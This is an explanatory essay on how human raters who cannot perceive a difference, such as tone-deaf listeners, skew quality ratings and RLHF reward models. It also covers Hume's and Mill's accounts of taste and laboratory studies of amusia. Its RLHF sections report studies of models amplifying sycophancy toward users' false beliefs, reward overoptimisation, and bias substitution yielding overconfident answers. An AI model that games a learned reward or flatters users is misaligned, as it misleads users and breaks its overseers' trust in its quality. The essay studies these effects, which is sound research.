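# Rating subjective quality when some human raters lack the relevant perceptual capacity

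## How ratings of quality are collected and used to train AI

People who build AI systems for music, speech, images or prose rely on human raters to judge the quality of the output. They use the ratings to rank systems and to train them. This is a problem when a rater lacks the perceptual capacity the question requires. Perceptual capacity here means the ability to detect a given difference in sound, taste, smell or sight. Testers measure it by whether a person's answers are right, regardless of what the person likes.

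Suppose a music generator produces two versions of a song. The voice is in tune in clip A and slightly flat in clip B, which is also a little louder. Three people listen to both clips and choose the better one. Ruth hears the flat notes and picks A. Tom notices only the difference in loudness and picks B. Inés hears the flat notes as clearly as Ruth does, but she thinks they give the voice some character and also picks B. The developer records one vote for A and two for B.

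Tom lacks the capacity, so his vote rests on a proxy cue, an easily perceived feature that a rater uses in place of the quality being rated. Ruth and Inés have a taste difference, since they perceive the same thing and like different things. Other people could also have voted for B. Paul has an expertise gap. He would pass any test of pitch hearing, but he has never sung or played, does not think to follow the voice apart from the band, and misses the fault. Dana, who earns a fixed sum per task, clicks B before either clip has finished. The file records all four of these votes in the same way, though going back to the raters would reveal the differences.

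| Why the rater chose B | Separate test of pitch hearing | The same pair a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Missing perceptual capacity (Tom) | Fails | B again if he follows loudness; a coin toss if he guesses |
| Expertise gap (Paul) | Passes | Unsteady, and may change once someone points out the fault |
| Taste difference (Inés) | Passes | Mostly B again |
| Carelessness (Dana) | Passes if she pays attention | A coin toss, or whichever button is nearest |

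*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes the same point about labelled data in general, based on a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with people who run or do annotation work. It identifies five sources of trouble: annotators who do not follow the instructions, unclear instructions, data that contain too little information, dependence on personal values, and annotators from the wrong population. Dana did not follow the instructions, and Inés's ratings depend on her personal values. Tom is harder to classify. Clip B contains enough information, but Tom cannot perceive it, so the closest category is the wrong population, for which the remedy is to filter annotators. Developers need to identify the right source because the remedies conflict. A developer who discards Inés's ratings along with Dana's loses a real preference, but keeping Tom's as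 well would train the model on a preference about tuning that nobody holds.

Harvey and her co-authors recommend asking the same person the same question twice, which research teams rarely do. In a count they cite, 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported it. Repetition would expose Dana but not Tom, who picks the louder clip every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, noting that a rater who steadily answers a different question from the one on the screen will look perfectly reliable. They use consistency as the main sign of a real preference, and borrow from survey research the term "non-attitude" for an answer that a person gives without holding any opinion. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters from a dataset on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

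Researchers can establish how often raters disagree more easily than why. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of paired chatbot answers and found real disagreement over which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs from the two collections, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and little from mistakes by raters. That is probably right for length and format. It is less clear for errors, because the team did not test the raters and so could not distinguish those who missed an error from those who noticed it and did not mind.

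### Scores on a scale

The older way to collect ratings is to present one item at a time and ask for a score, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average over raters is called the mean opinion score (MOS). *Video MOS vs Speech MOS* (Pinson, 2025) reports that speech tests typically collect 6 to 12 ratings per recording, while video tests typically collect 15 or 24 per clip.

Reporting such an average relies on an assumption that Pieper and Voran (2026) state in full in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*. They assume that each file has a true quality Y, that each rater's votes centre on Y + δ, where δ is that rater's bias, and that the biases average to zero over the whole pool of raters. If so, the variance of the mean's random error is the variance of a single vote divided by the number of votes, so the mean approaches Y as votes accumulate.

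The condition on δ fails when some raters lack the relevant perceptual capacity. Suppose two thirds of the raters hear the flat notes in clip B and give it a 2 on average, while the other third cannot hear them and give it a 4. The mean settles at 2.67, and adding raters from the same pool only makes it more likely to fall close to that value. Pieper and Voran treat it as an axiom that the mean of very many votes is the true quality, and on that reading 2.67 is the quality of clip B for the people who took the test. That figure may be the useful one for a company that wants to please exactly those people, but it doesn't measure whether the singing is in tune.

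Scale scores have another weakness, because even listeners with perfect hearing stretch the scale to fit what they hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with recordings from 187 speech systems that had been scored in a single test, and played only those from the best 11 systems to new listeners. Many of these samples now received a 1, though none had in the original test, and the lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points even though its recordings had not changed. A score therefore means little without the details of the test, but Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, found that most of the speech-synthesis papers they surveyed from 2021 and 2022 left out the scale labels, the increments or the instructions to listeners.

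### Paired comparisons

The alternative is to show raters two items and ask which is better. Raters no longer have to decide what a 4 means, so a generous rater and a harsh one can give the same answer.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring items against comparing them in pairs on seven tasks, each with 100 online workers split at random between the two formats. In one task, some workers estimated the frequency of single piano notes, and others heard notes in pairs and said which was higher. The direct comparisons were wrong 20% of the time, against 31% when the researchers turned the numerical estimates into comparisons. Comparing was also faster, with a median time for the task of 66 seconds, against 134 seconds for estimating.

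The piano task has a right answer, so taste cannot explain the errors. Even in the better format, raters got one comparison in five wrong. The experiment does not show how many of these errors came from poor pitch hearing and how many from haste or bad headphones. Comparison reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and it cannot help a rater who perceives no difference between two clips.

What such a rater does next depends partly on the form. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, describes a common layout with five options and "tie" in the middle, and an eight-point layout from early work on Anthropic's Claude models that has no tie. If Tom did not notice the loudness, he could at least report on the five-point form that the clips sound alike. On the eight-point form he would have to choose a clip, and his choice would be recorded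 as a preference even though he had no answer.

To turn many votes into one score per item, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two items. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both does not change the probability. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

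In this basic form, each item has a single score that holds for everyone, and all disagreement is chance variation around it. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, a 2025 paper comparing methods, lists three reasons why comparisons are noisy: raters use subjective criteria, weigh them differently, and may perceive the difference between two items poorly. The model treats all three as chance variation, although some versions give each rater a separate reliability.

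Raters who cannot hear the tuning shrink the better clip's lead if they guess, but they can reverse the ranking if they share a proxy cue such as loudness. For example, if clip A leads clip B by two points among people who hear the tuning, 88% of them choose A. If 30% of all raters cannot hear it and guess, A's share falls to 77% and its fitted lead to 1.19 points. If those 30% instead choose the louder clip, B, nine times in ten, the lead drops to 0.60 points. If they make up half the pool, A gets 49% of the votes and the out-of-tune clip comes out ahead.

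### From votes to a trained system

Inaccurate ratings do limited harm when they are used only to rank finished systems, but they can do more when developers train on them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes how this procedure is applied to music. The best-known example is MusicRL, a music generator whose developers collected about 300,000 pairwise votes.

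The developer starts with a generator that can already produce passable clips. The generator makes two clips for each prompt, and raters choose the better one. If several people judge the same pair, the developer commonly keeps only the majority choice, so two votes for clip B and one for clip A become "B is better". The resulting preference data is a long list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected clip.

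The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Training adjusts the model so that the choices the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from these numbers match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model can then score clips that no human has heard. Much of the raters' disagreement is lost at this step. Zhang and co-authors found that reward models' scores for two answers differed about as much when raters had disagreed about the pair as when they had agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

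In the last step, the generator produces new clips, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring clips more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator has drifted from its starting point. A smaller β lets the generator move further from that point to increase the reward.

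### Why training magnifies errors in the votes

In the best possible solution to that last step, a clip's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Raters like Tom might lead a reward model to give loud clips one extra point and otherwise score all clips the same. A one-point difference corresponds to raters choosing the louder of two otherwise equal clips 73% of the time. Training amplifies this preference more when β is smaller. If 10% of the generator's clips were loud before training, the share rises to 23% with β at 1, to 69% with β at one third, and to 94% with β at one fifth.

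Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version for any trait of a chatbot's answers, with agreement with a user's false belief as their main case. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated, among the original system's outputs, with a weight that grows exponentially with reward. The bias comes from the preference data, and optimisation only enlarges it. The effect also depends on what the original system produces, so training cannot make loud clips more common if the generator never makes them.

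Measurements of the reward model alone can miss these effects. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random errors in 25% of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 0.843 to 0.804, and a "systematic shift" in the labels also did little damage. Those results come from fixed pairs of answers, before any model had been trained to score highly on the reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared rewards learned from noisy and error-free choices, both before and after such training. The noisy version was closer to the true reward on the data used to learn it, but further from it on the behaviour that emerged after optimisation.

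Training an AI against a learned reward model can lead to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while quality as judged by humans improves for a time and then declines. This can happen even when raters are careful, because any reward model is an imperfect copy of their judgement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports an experiment in which human evaluators found a language model better after 79 training steps and much worse after 158, though its learned reward had risen throughout.

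Correcting for one proxy cue can shift the bias to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this with length, a cue that chatbot raters tend to favour. When they penalised long answers during training, the answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, because the training pressure had shifted to another feature that the reward model favoured. Among 30 published methods for removing such biases, they found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. Similarly, if a developer evened out the loudness of every clip before the vote, Tom would lose one of his cues but would still have to choose, so he would base his choice on some other feature.

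### Scalable oversight

The same difficulty arises whenever people supervise AI work that they cannot judge well unaided, such as a proof too long to follow or a program too large to read. Methods for supervising such work are called scalable oversight. The supervisor still has to approve or reject the work, and that verdict may still be used in training.

In cases like those, it is often hard to tell whether a supervisor missed a flaw or saw it and judged it harmless, because nobody has an independent measure of what the supervisor can detect. Such a measure is available for music and taste. A tester can play two tones and ask which is higher, or dissolve a known amount of sugar in one of two glasses and ask which is sweeter. These questions have correct answers that don't depend on what the person enjoys. The tester can then ask the same person which song or drink they prefer. With both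 results, a researcher can compare the votes of people who detect a difference with the votes of those who don't, and measure how far the second group moves the final score.

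## When an unusual rating is a mistake and when it is a different taste

Ruth and Inés pass a pitch test that Tom fails, which can show that they hear the flat notes in clip B and he does not. But Ruth chooses clip A and Inés chooses clip B, so the test can't show that Ruth's choice is right. Philosophers have long argued about whether a preference can be mistaken, and many still discuss the problem as David Hume set it out in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

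Hume starts from the common view that only one of a thousand different opinions on a subject can be true, because opinions refer to facts, while a thousand different feelings about a poem can all be right, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Yet anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd to Hume as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He wants to explain this absurdity while still holding that beauty exists only in the mind.

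### The fever and the key

Hume argues that a man with a fever would not insist that he could judge flavours, and a man with jaundice would not claim to judge colours. Each sense has a sound state and a defective one, and Hume takes the standard from the sound state. If people in that state largely agree in what they feel, their agreement gives us an idea of perfect beauty, much as we take an object's real colour to be the one it shows in daylight to a healthy eye.

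This comparison fits a passing illness better than a lifelong incapacity. The feverish man remembers how soup tasted last week, so he discounts his own judgment. Someone who has never heard small differences in pitch has no such memory and no reason to doubt himself, so other people need a way to detect the incapacity.

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which Sancho Panza boasts that judgement in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine that people expected to be excellent. One said it was good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other agreed that it was good, but noticed iron instead. Everyone laughed at them until the cask was emptied and an old key on a leather thong turned up at the bottom.

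The key shows that the kinsmen had detected something real. They gave their verdicts before anyone could check, and leather and iron are unlikely guesses. But the evidence is weaker than Hume suggests. Each man named one of the two foreign tastes and missed the other, and nobody tested whether they would also have complained about a clean cask. Laboratory tests of perceptual capacity use many trials for this reason. Hume also distinguishes the capacity from its proof. If the cask had never been emptied, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate but harder to demonstrate.

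The key does not show that the leather and iron made the wine worse. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that nothing in the story connects those tastes with a judgement of the wine's quality. The people who laughed were wrong to think the kinsmen had imagined the tastes, but not wrong to enjoy the wine. A third drinker might taste the leather and like it. Wine writers today use "leather" as praise for some old reds.

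Hume fills the gap with rules of art, which are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. He says that producing such a rule is like finding the key. The good critic first gets the bad critic to accept a principle, using examples in which the bad critic feels its force himself. He then shows that the same quality is present to a smaller degree in the disputed work, so the bad critic must conclude that the fault lies in himself.

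A tester could try this on Tom by playing him a voice so far out of tune that he winces, then reducing the error until he stops noticing it. If clip B contains a smaller amount of the same error, Tom has missed something he dislikes. This is a good argument because it appeals only to Tom's own preferences. It doesn't work on Inés, who hears the small error and likes it, or on a listener who doesn't mind any amount of mistuning. It also assumes that anything unpleasant in a large amount is unpleasant in a small amount, which isn't true of salt, for example.

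Windsor thinks that Hume's "must" is too strong for a related reason. One disciple in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* has a receding hand that is far too large. That is a blemish in an Italian baroque painting, but it might not be in a cubist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* draws a possible rule from the wine story: an aftertaste of iron or leather reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine. It notes that such a rule predicts only how a drinker will probably react. A drinker who reacts differently is then an exception to the rule, and showing that he has made an error takes further argument.

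### How to recognise a good judge

Delicacy, Hume's word for fine sensitivity, is one of the five marks of a true judge. The others are practice in the particular art, comparison among many works, freedom from prejudice, and the good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and what purpose it serves. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of people with all five. Tom lacks delicacy. Paul, who can hear pitch but has never learned to follow a voice, lacks practice, and Hume thinks people like him can improve. He says many people perceive beauty only faintly on their own but relish a fine detail once someone points it out.

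Windsor argues that delicacy in the arts is mostly delicacy of imagination, as when a trained musician hears two sounds as an octave, and that it includes the feeling that follows. A pitch test measures only the most literal part of this delicacy, so a listener could score perfectly on one and still be a poor judge of a song.

Hume expects some disagreement even among good judges, and he calls it blameless when it comes from temperament or from the customs of an age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Inés resembles the person in his essay who "pardons twenty absurdities and defects" for one moving stroke. Commentators dispute how much disagreement Hume allows. Some think his true judges are ideal beings who never disagree, while others think they are real people with preferences they can't shed.

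The best-known objection is that the account is circular. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, which Windsor quotes, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. Anyone hoping to recruit such critics would have nowhere to start. Windsor replies that Hume can identify good works independently, by whether they last. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased Paris and London. Rules drawn from works like his can be used to identify people with delicacy, who can then judge other work.

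Lasting approval is an imperfect guide to quality. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and did not recover until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit the critic Roberto Longhi with reviving his reputation. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who prompts the approval, as long as it becomes general and lasts. He is less confident about Hume's claim that the underlying feelings are universal, and suggests instead that there are separate "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own standards.

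A song that a machine generated this morning can't be judged by whether it lasts, but its raters can be given a test with known answers. Such a test can show who hears a flat note without people first agreeing on which songs are good. This avoids the circle for perceptual capacity, but does little for the other marks of a good critic. Someone still has to decide whether a critic has compared the right works, which takes the same kind of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a regress and notes that more recent commentators worry about it more than about the circle.

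### Whether a liking can be wrong

A relativist can accept every result about detection and deny that any of them matters. If Tom enjoys clip B more, no score on a pitch test makes that false. Hume largely agrees. On the encyclopedia's reading, even the worst critic says nothing false when he ranks one work above another, however misguided his feeling. Hume's example of Ogilby and Milton persuades only those who already rank Milton higher, and he admits that people happily treat tastes as equal when the works are close, as two clips that differ by a few flat notes are.

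Philosophers who follow Kant object more strongly. In *Aesthetic Normativity and Knowing How To Go On*, Hannah Ginsborg observes that when people criticise someone's taste, they criticise the liking itself, because the thing liked doesn't deserve it. This describes ordinary talk about taste quite well. A relativist will say that such talk is unjustified, and the observation alone can't settle whether it is.

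Even if the relativist is right that a liking can't be wrong, a person can be wrong about what caused it. Hume held that feelings do not represent their causes and that people easily attach them to things that didn't cause them. Tom's pleasure in clip B comes from its loudness. He is right if he reports that he enjoyed the clip, but if he reports that it has the better singing, he is basing a claim about the singing on a feeling that the singing did not produce.

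Suppose true judges exist and have been found. Jerrold Levinson, a contemporary defender of Hume's approach, asks why anyone else should care what these ideal critics enjoy. According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), he answers that people have reason to care if listening to the critics will bring them more aesthetic pleasure. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, adds that on Levinson's view an artwork's value lies in the rewarding experiences it can give to ideal critics, so people who want such experiences should develop their own sensibilities to be more like the critics'.

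That is a good reason for Paul, who can learn, but a poor one for Tom if his deficit is permanent, because he will never feel the promised pleasure. Jeffrey Wieand, another philosopher in this debate, holds that the critics are still useful to someone who can't change, since they tell him whether his taste is good or bad. *A Psychological Interpretation* rejects this with an example from colour vision. Some women have four types of colour receptor instead of the usual three. A wall that looks uniform to most people might look to them like patches of clashing colours, because people with three types made and painted nearly everything. Their finer discrimination could leave them worse off, and other people feel no urge to measure themselves against it. Hume conceded that a very delicate palate for food can be a great inconvenience, but he insisted that a delicate taste for beauty is always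 desirable.

Levinson also worries that ideal critics would have no personal taste left, because they would all have the same preferences. He replies that they could still choose freely among works of equal value. Riggle doubts that such choices amount to a personality, but he also doubts that people have any aesthetic reason to want a unique one.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler qualification for judging which of two pleasures is worth more in a life, which is to have experienced both. He held that the more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all such judges decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. It is also higher in quality if they would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower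 Pleasures*, summarizes Mill as holding that only the feelings and judgement of experienced and competent assessors can measure pleasures.

It is hard to define what counts as experience. Tom has listened to both clips in full but has never heard the difference in tuning between them. Mill requires judges to have the capacity for both pleasures as well as exposure to them. He argues that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones, rather than deliberately choosing the lower. That may be true of many of them, but if choosing the lower pleasure is itself the evidence of lost capacity, no vote could count against the higher one. A separate test removes this problem for pitch. Inés passes it, so nobody can dismiss her vote for clip B as a failure to hear the difference. An equivalent test for poetry is much harder to specify.

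A judge may also lose some of her access to the simpler pleasure as she becomes competent. After years of training, Ruth may be unable to hear a song the way Tom does. If so, she is comparing two experiences of her own, neither of which is his. Where competent judges differ, Mill lets the majority decide, but this gives no reason to think that the minority has misheard anything.

### Questions about faults and questions about preference

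Hume says that whether a particular person has delicacy and good sense is a question of fact, even where people dispute the answer. Some questions about the work are also questions of fact. "Does the voice fall below the pitch of the band?" has a right answer, which an instrument could check, and raters who can't hear the difference can't help answer it. Tom can answer "Which clip do you prefer?" as well as anyone, because the only right answer is the rater's own preference.

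"Is there a fault here?" falls between these, because "fault" already contains a judgement. Hume noticed this when he discussed the Italian poet Ariosto, whose stories break the accepted rules. He wrote that if the supposed faults turn out to please, they "cannot be faults", and the rule is wrong. The question has a right answer once the developer says what the work was meant to do. A flat note is a fault in a clip that should match a written melody, but it may not be one in a blues song whose singer bends the pitch on purpose. "Is clip A better?" may have no right answer even then, since Ruth and Inés can agree on every note and still disagree about the song.

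### Three targets for a rating

A developer who collects votes on which clip is better therefore has to decide what the votes should measure. Suppose that 60 of 100 listeners hear the flat notes, and 42 of those 60 prefer clip A. Only 4 of the other 40 prefer it, because most of them judge by loudness.

If the target is what the audience enjoys, clip B wins by 54 votes to 46. This is a reasonable target for background music in a shop, provided the raters resemble the customers. One hearing may still mislead, since Hume warns that some showy beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome.

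If the target is what capable judges would say, only the 60 count, and 70% of them choose clip A. This target suits a developer who sells to musicians or wants to find errors. But judges with finer hearing than any customer may demand repairs that no customer can hear. *A Psychological Interpretation* treats a critical standard as a forecast of what a typical person is capable of enjoying, and points out that the forecast is less useful the more people differ.

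The remaining option is to aim for what all 100 listeners would prefer if they could all hear the difference. This resembles the idea, familiar from work on AI alignment, of aiming for the judgements people would reach on full reflection. Clip A has 42 known votes and 40 votes are missing, so its share lies between 42% and 82%. It wins if more than 8 of the 40 would choose it. If their preferences matched those of the other listeners, 28 would, but their preferences might differ. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people are unlikely to know reliably how an idealised version of themselves would respond to a work, because refining a taste also changes it and because what a person appreciates depends partly on their own history.

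A tester can get a fair estimate for Paul by pointing out the flat notes and playing the clips again. The closest a tester can come with Tom is to exaggerate the mistuning until he hears it, but this shows how he feels about a different and worse recording. It is also unclear why Tom should want a song chosen to suit people who hear the mistuning, since a flat note he can't hear doesn't make the song any worse for him. But sometimes a rater is affected by something he can't perceive. A drinker who can't taste the iron in wine still swallows it, so he has good reason to want the opinion of someone who can taste it.

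## Laboratory evidence on people who cannot hear, taste or smell a difference

Psychologists have tested people's ability to detect small differences in pitch, certain bitter compounds and a smell found in some pork. In the most useful experiments, they also asked the same people how much they liked things that differed only in that respect.

### Congenital amusia

Congenital amusia, or tone-deafness, is a lifelong deficit in perceiving fine pitch differences. Hearing loss, brain injury and lack of exposure to music do not explain it. According to Hoarau et al. (2024), people with amusia have difficulty noticing an out-of-key note, singing in tune and recognising a familiar melody without its words.

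Lévêque, Fakche and colleagues (2026), in *Atypical Change Detection in Sound Sequences*, measured the smallest pitch difference that 11 amusic adults and 11 matched controls could reliably detect. The average was 0.84 of a semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys) for the amusic group and 0.25 for the controls. The groups overlapped, as the most sensitive amusic listener had a threshold of 0.2 of a semitone and the least sensitive control had one of 0.71.

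In another task, the same people pressed a button whenever a repeating tone changed. The amusic listeners were clearly worse than the controls at noticing a rise of a quarter of a semitone, but the gap was smaller for a slight drop in loudness. A listener like Tom can therefore miss a difference in tuning and still notice one in loudness.

The core deficit in amusia may be in short-term memory for pitch rather than in pitch discrimination, a hypothesis that Lévêque and her co-authors discuss. Amusic listeners struggle to compare short melodies even when the notes differ by more than their own discrimination threshold, and they do worse as the pause between two tones grows. A memory deficit would matter when people rate clips in pairs, because the rater has to remember the first clip while listening to the second.

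Amusic people still process pitch to some extent. Tillmann et al. (2023) review experiments in which they responded normally to pitch when they were not asked to judge it. Their brains can also react to a wrong note that they fail to report, so a rater who can't point out a wrong note may still like the song a little less because of it. The deficit also matters less when other cues are available. Hoarau and co-authors found that amusic listeners were worse than controls at recognising emotion in a single spoken vowel, but not in a whole sentence.

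Amusia runs in families. *The genetic basis of music ability* (Tan, McPherson and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which 39% of the parents, siblings and children of amusic people were also amusic, compared with 3% in control families. Relatives share a musical environment as well as genes, so this alone doesn't establish a genetic cause. But *Congenital Amusia Persists in the Developing Brain after Daily Music Listening* (Mignault Goulet, Moreau and colleagues, 2012) found the same deficit in children aged 10 to 13, and a period of daily listening did not remove it. An expertise gap like Paul's, by contrast, can be closed with attention and practice.

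### How testers diagnose it

Asking people whether they are tone-deaf is a poor way to identify amusia. Wise, Sloboda and Peretz, in *Progress in Understanding 'Tone Deafness'*, report that about 17% of Western adults call themselves tone-deaf, but that most of them are not amusic. Many are probably just unhappy with their singing.

Researchers mostly use the Montreal Battery of Evaluation of Amusia, a set of six listening tests. In four of them, the listener hears two short melodies, two seconds apart, and says whether they were the same. Half of the 30 pairs are identical. In the other half, the second melody contains a small change, which is different in each test: a note outside the key, a note that reverses the direction of the tune, a note that changes only the size of a step, or a change of rhythm. The fifth test asks whether a piece is a march or a waltz, and the sixth asks whether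 the listener has heard a melody earlier in the session. Most of the tests also include one pair with an obvious difference, to catch people who aren't paying attention.

Guessing earns about 15 out of 30 points on each test. A common rule counts people as amusic if they average below 23 on the six tests. Some laboratories use only the three pitch tests and count people as amusic if they score 65 or lower out of a combined 90.

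Vuvan, Paquette and colleagues (2017), in *The Montreal Protocol for Identification of Amusia*, argue that the battery should be only one step in a longer process. Their process starts with an online test of about half an hour. A possible amusic scores below 70% both at telling melodies apart and at spotting out-of-key notes, but above 70% at spotting a delay that puts a melody off the beat. The person must also report a related difficulty, such as being unable to tell whether they are singing in tune. People who meet these conditions then take the full battery in the laboratory, along with a hearing test and tests of reasoning and memory that rule out other reasons for a low score.

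The number of correct answers can still mislead, because some people hear a difference but are reluctant to say "different". Suppose that Leo says "different" for half of the changed pairs and only 2% of the identical ones, while Mara says it for 74% of the changed pairs and 26% of the identical ones. Both are right 74% of the time, and both would fall below the cut-off. Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to give one answer, using the measure

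d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where a hit is a correct "different", a false alarm is a wrong one, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Leo's d′ is about 2.1 and Mara's is 1.3, so Leo discriminates better and is just more cautious. Vuvan and co-authors scored 175 people both ways. Counting correct answers flagged eight of them as possible amusics, and d′ flagged five of those eight.

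### Why estimates of its prevalence differ

For decades most researchers gave the prevalence of amusia as 4%. The number comes from *On tune deafness (dysmelodia)* (Kalmus and Fry, 1980), in which 604 British adults listened to 26 well-known tunes, 17 of them containing wrong notes. Kalmus and Fry counted anyone who missed the errors in three or more of those 17 tunes as "tune deaf", which was 4.2% of the sample.

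Kalmus and Fry chose the limit of three by comparing a BBC listening panel with people who called themselves tone-deaf. Nobody on the panel had missed more than two. The limit separated these two extreme groups, but most people fall between them. Henry and McAuley (2010), in *On the Prevalence of Congenital Amusia*, found at least 20 papers since 2000 that repeated the 4% figure, 16 of which cited Kalmus and Fry.

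The Montreal Battery has a similar problem. Its designers placed the cut-off two standard deviations below the average score. If scores follow a normal curve, 2.28% of people fall below that line. If everyone's hearing improved equally and the designers recalculated the average, 2.28% would still be classed as amusic. The actual scores have a longer tail at the low end, and Henry and McAuley show that this raises the share to 3.2%. A slightly longer tail would produce exactly 4%. They conclude that the percentage depends on the shape of the distribution and the choice of cut-off, and doesn't measure how many people have a distinct disorder.

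In *Revising the diagnosis of congenital amusia*, Pfeifer and Hamann (2015) gave 111 German students the battery in a laboratory and showed how much the diagnostic rule matters by applying several rules to their scores.

| Rule for calling a student amusic | Share of the 111 students |
|---|---|
| Below the sample's own cut-off on all six tests | 0% |
| Average of six tests below the sample's own cut-off | 5.4% |
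| Average of six tests below the published cut-off | 9.0% |
| Average of three pitch tests below the published cut-off | 13.5% |
| Below the published cut-off on at least one pitch test | 35% |

Peretz and Vuvan (2017) estimated that 1.5% of people have amusia, the figure most researchers now use. They tested 20,000 people without relying on volunteers who suspected they had a problem, and combined three listening tests with a questionnaire. Their sample was much larger than Kalmus and Fry's, and combining tests makes it less likely that someone is counted as amusic because of one bad result. Their figure is the better estimate of how many people have the full pattern of amusia, though it still depends on cut-offs.

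A developer can't use either percentage to predict how many raters will miss the flat notes in clip B, because that depends on how flat the notes are. The overlapping thresholds in the experiment by Lévêque's team suggest that if the voice is off by half a semitone, some amusic listeners will hear it and some controls won't. If it is off by a tenth of a semitone, most raters with no disorder could, like Tom, be unable to hear it.

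### Chords that amusic listeners do not mind

The best evidence that a missing perceptual capacity changes what people like comes from experiments on chords. Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others harsh, or dissonant. The two main acoustic explanations are that consonant chords may please because they have less beating or because they have harmonicity. Beating is a rapid flutter in loudness that makes a sound rough, and it occurs when tones close in frequency interfere. A sound has harmonicity when all its component frequencies are multiples of a single frequency, as 400 and 600 hertz are multiples of 200.

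Hearing harmonicity is closely related to hearing pitch, whereas beating is a fluctuation in loudness. Amusia is therefore a useful natural experiment, because an amusic listener should be unable to hear harmonicity but still able to hear beating.

Cousineau, McDermott and Peretz (2012), in *The basis of musical consonance as revealed by congenital amusia*, asked amusic listeners and controls with normal hearing to rate the pleasantness of three kinds of sound: chords of two or three notes, sung or played on a saxophone; artificial tones with or without beating; and artificial tones with or without harmonicity. The artificial tones came from McDermott, Lehr and Oxenham (2010), *Individual Differences Reveal the Basis of Consonance*. They removed the beating from a pair of tones by playing one to each ear, so that the two never mixed in the same ear. They removed harmonicity by shifting the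 component frequencies away from exact multiples of a fundamental frequency. They measured each preference by subtracting a person's rating of one version from that person's rating of the other. Among more than 250 listeners with ordinary hearing, those who most preferred harmonic tones also most preferred consonant chords.

In the 2012 experiment, the controls preferred consonant chords to dissonant ones, harmonic tones to inharmonic ones, and smooth tones to beating ones. The amusic listeners shared only the preference for smooth tones, and they disliked beating as much as the controls did. They rated dissonant chords about as pleasant as consonant ones and could not tell harmonic tones from inharmonic ones.

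The result is persuasive because the amusic listeners still had a normal dislike of beating. If they had rated everything alike, boredom, confusion about the scale or indifference to sound in general could have explained it. Their dislike of beating suggests that they understood the task and had opinions, and the preferences they lacked were those that depended on something they could not hear.

A later experiment found a less complete loss. Marin, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Affective evaluation of simultaneous tone combinations in congenital amusia*, tested 13 amusic listeners and 13 controls on 48 two-note chords, played once with piano sounds and once with pure tones. With the piano sounds, the amusic listeners still rated consonant chords as more pleasant. With pure tones the effect was weaker. The team then calculated how rough and how harmonic each chord was. Both measures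 predicted the controls' ratings, but only roughness predicted those of the amusic group.

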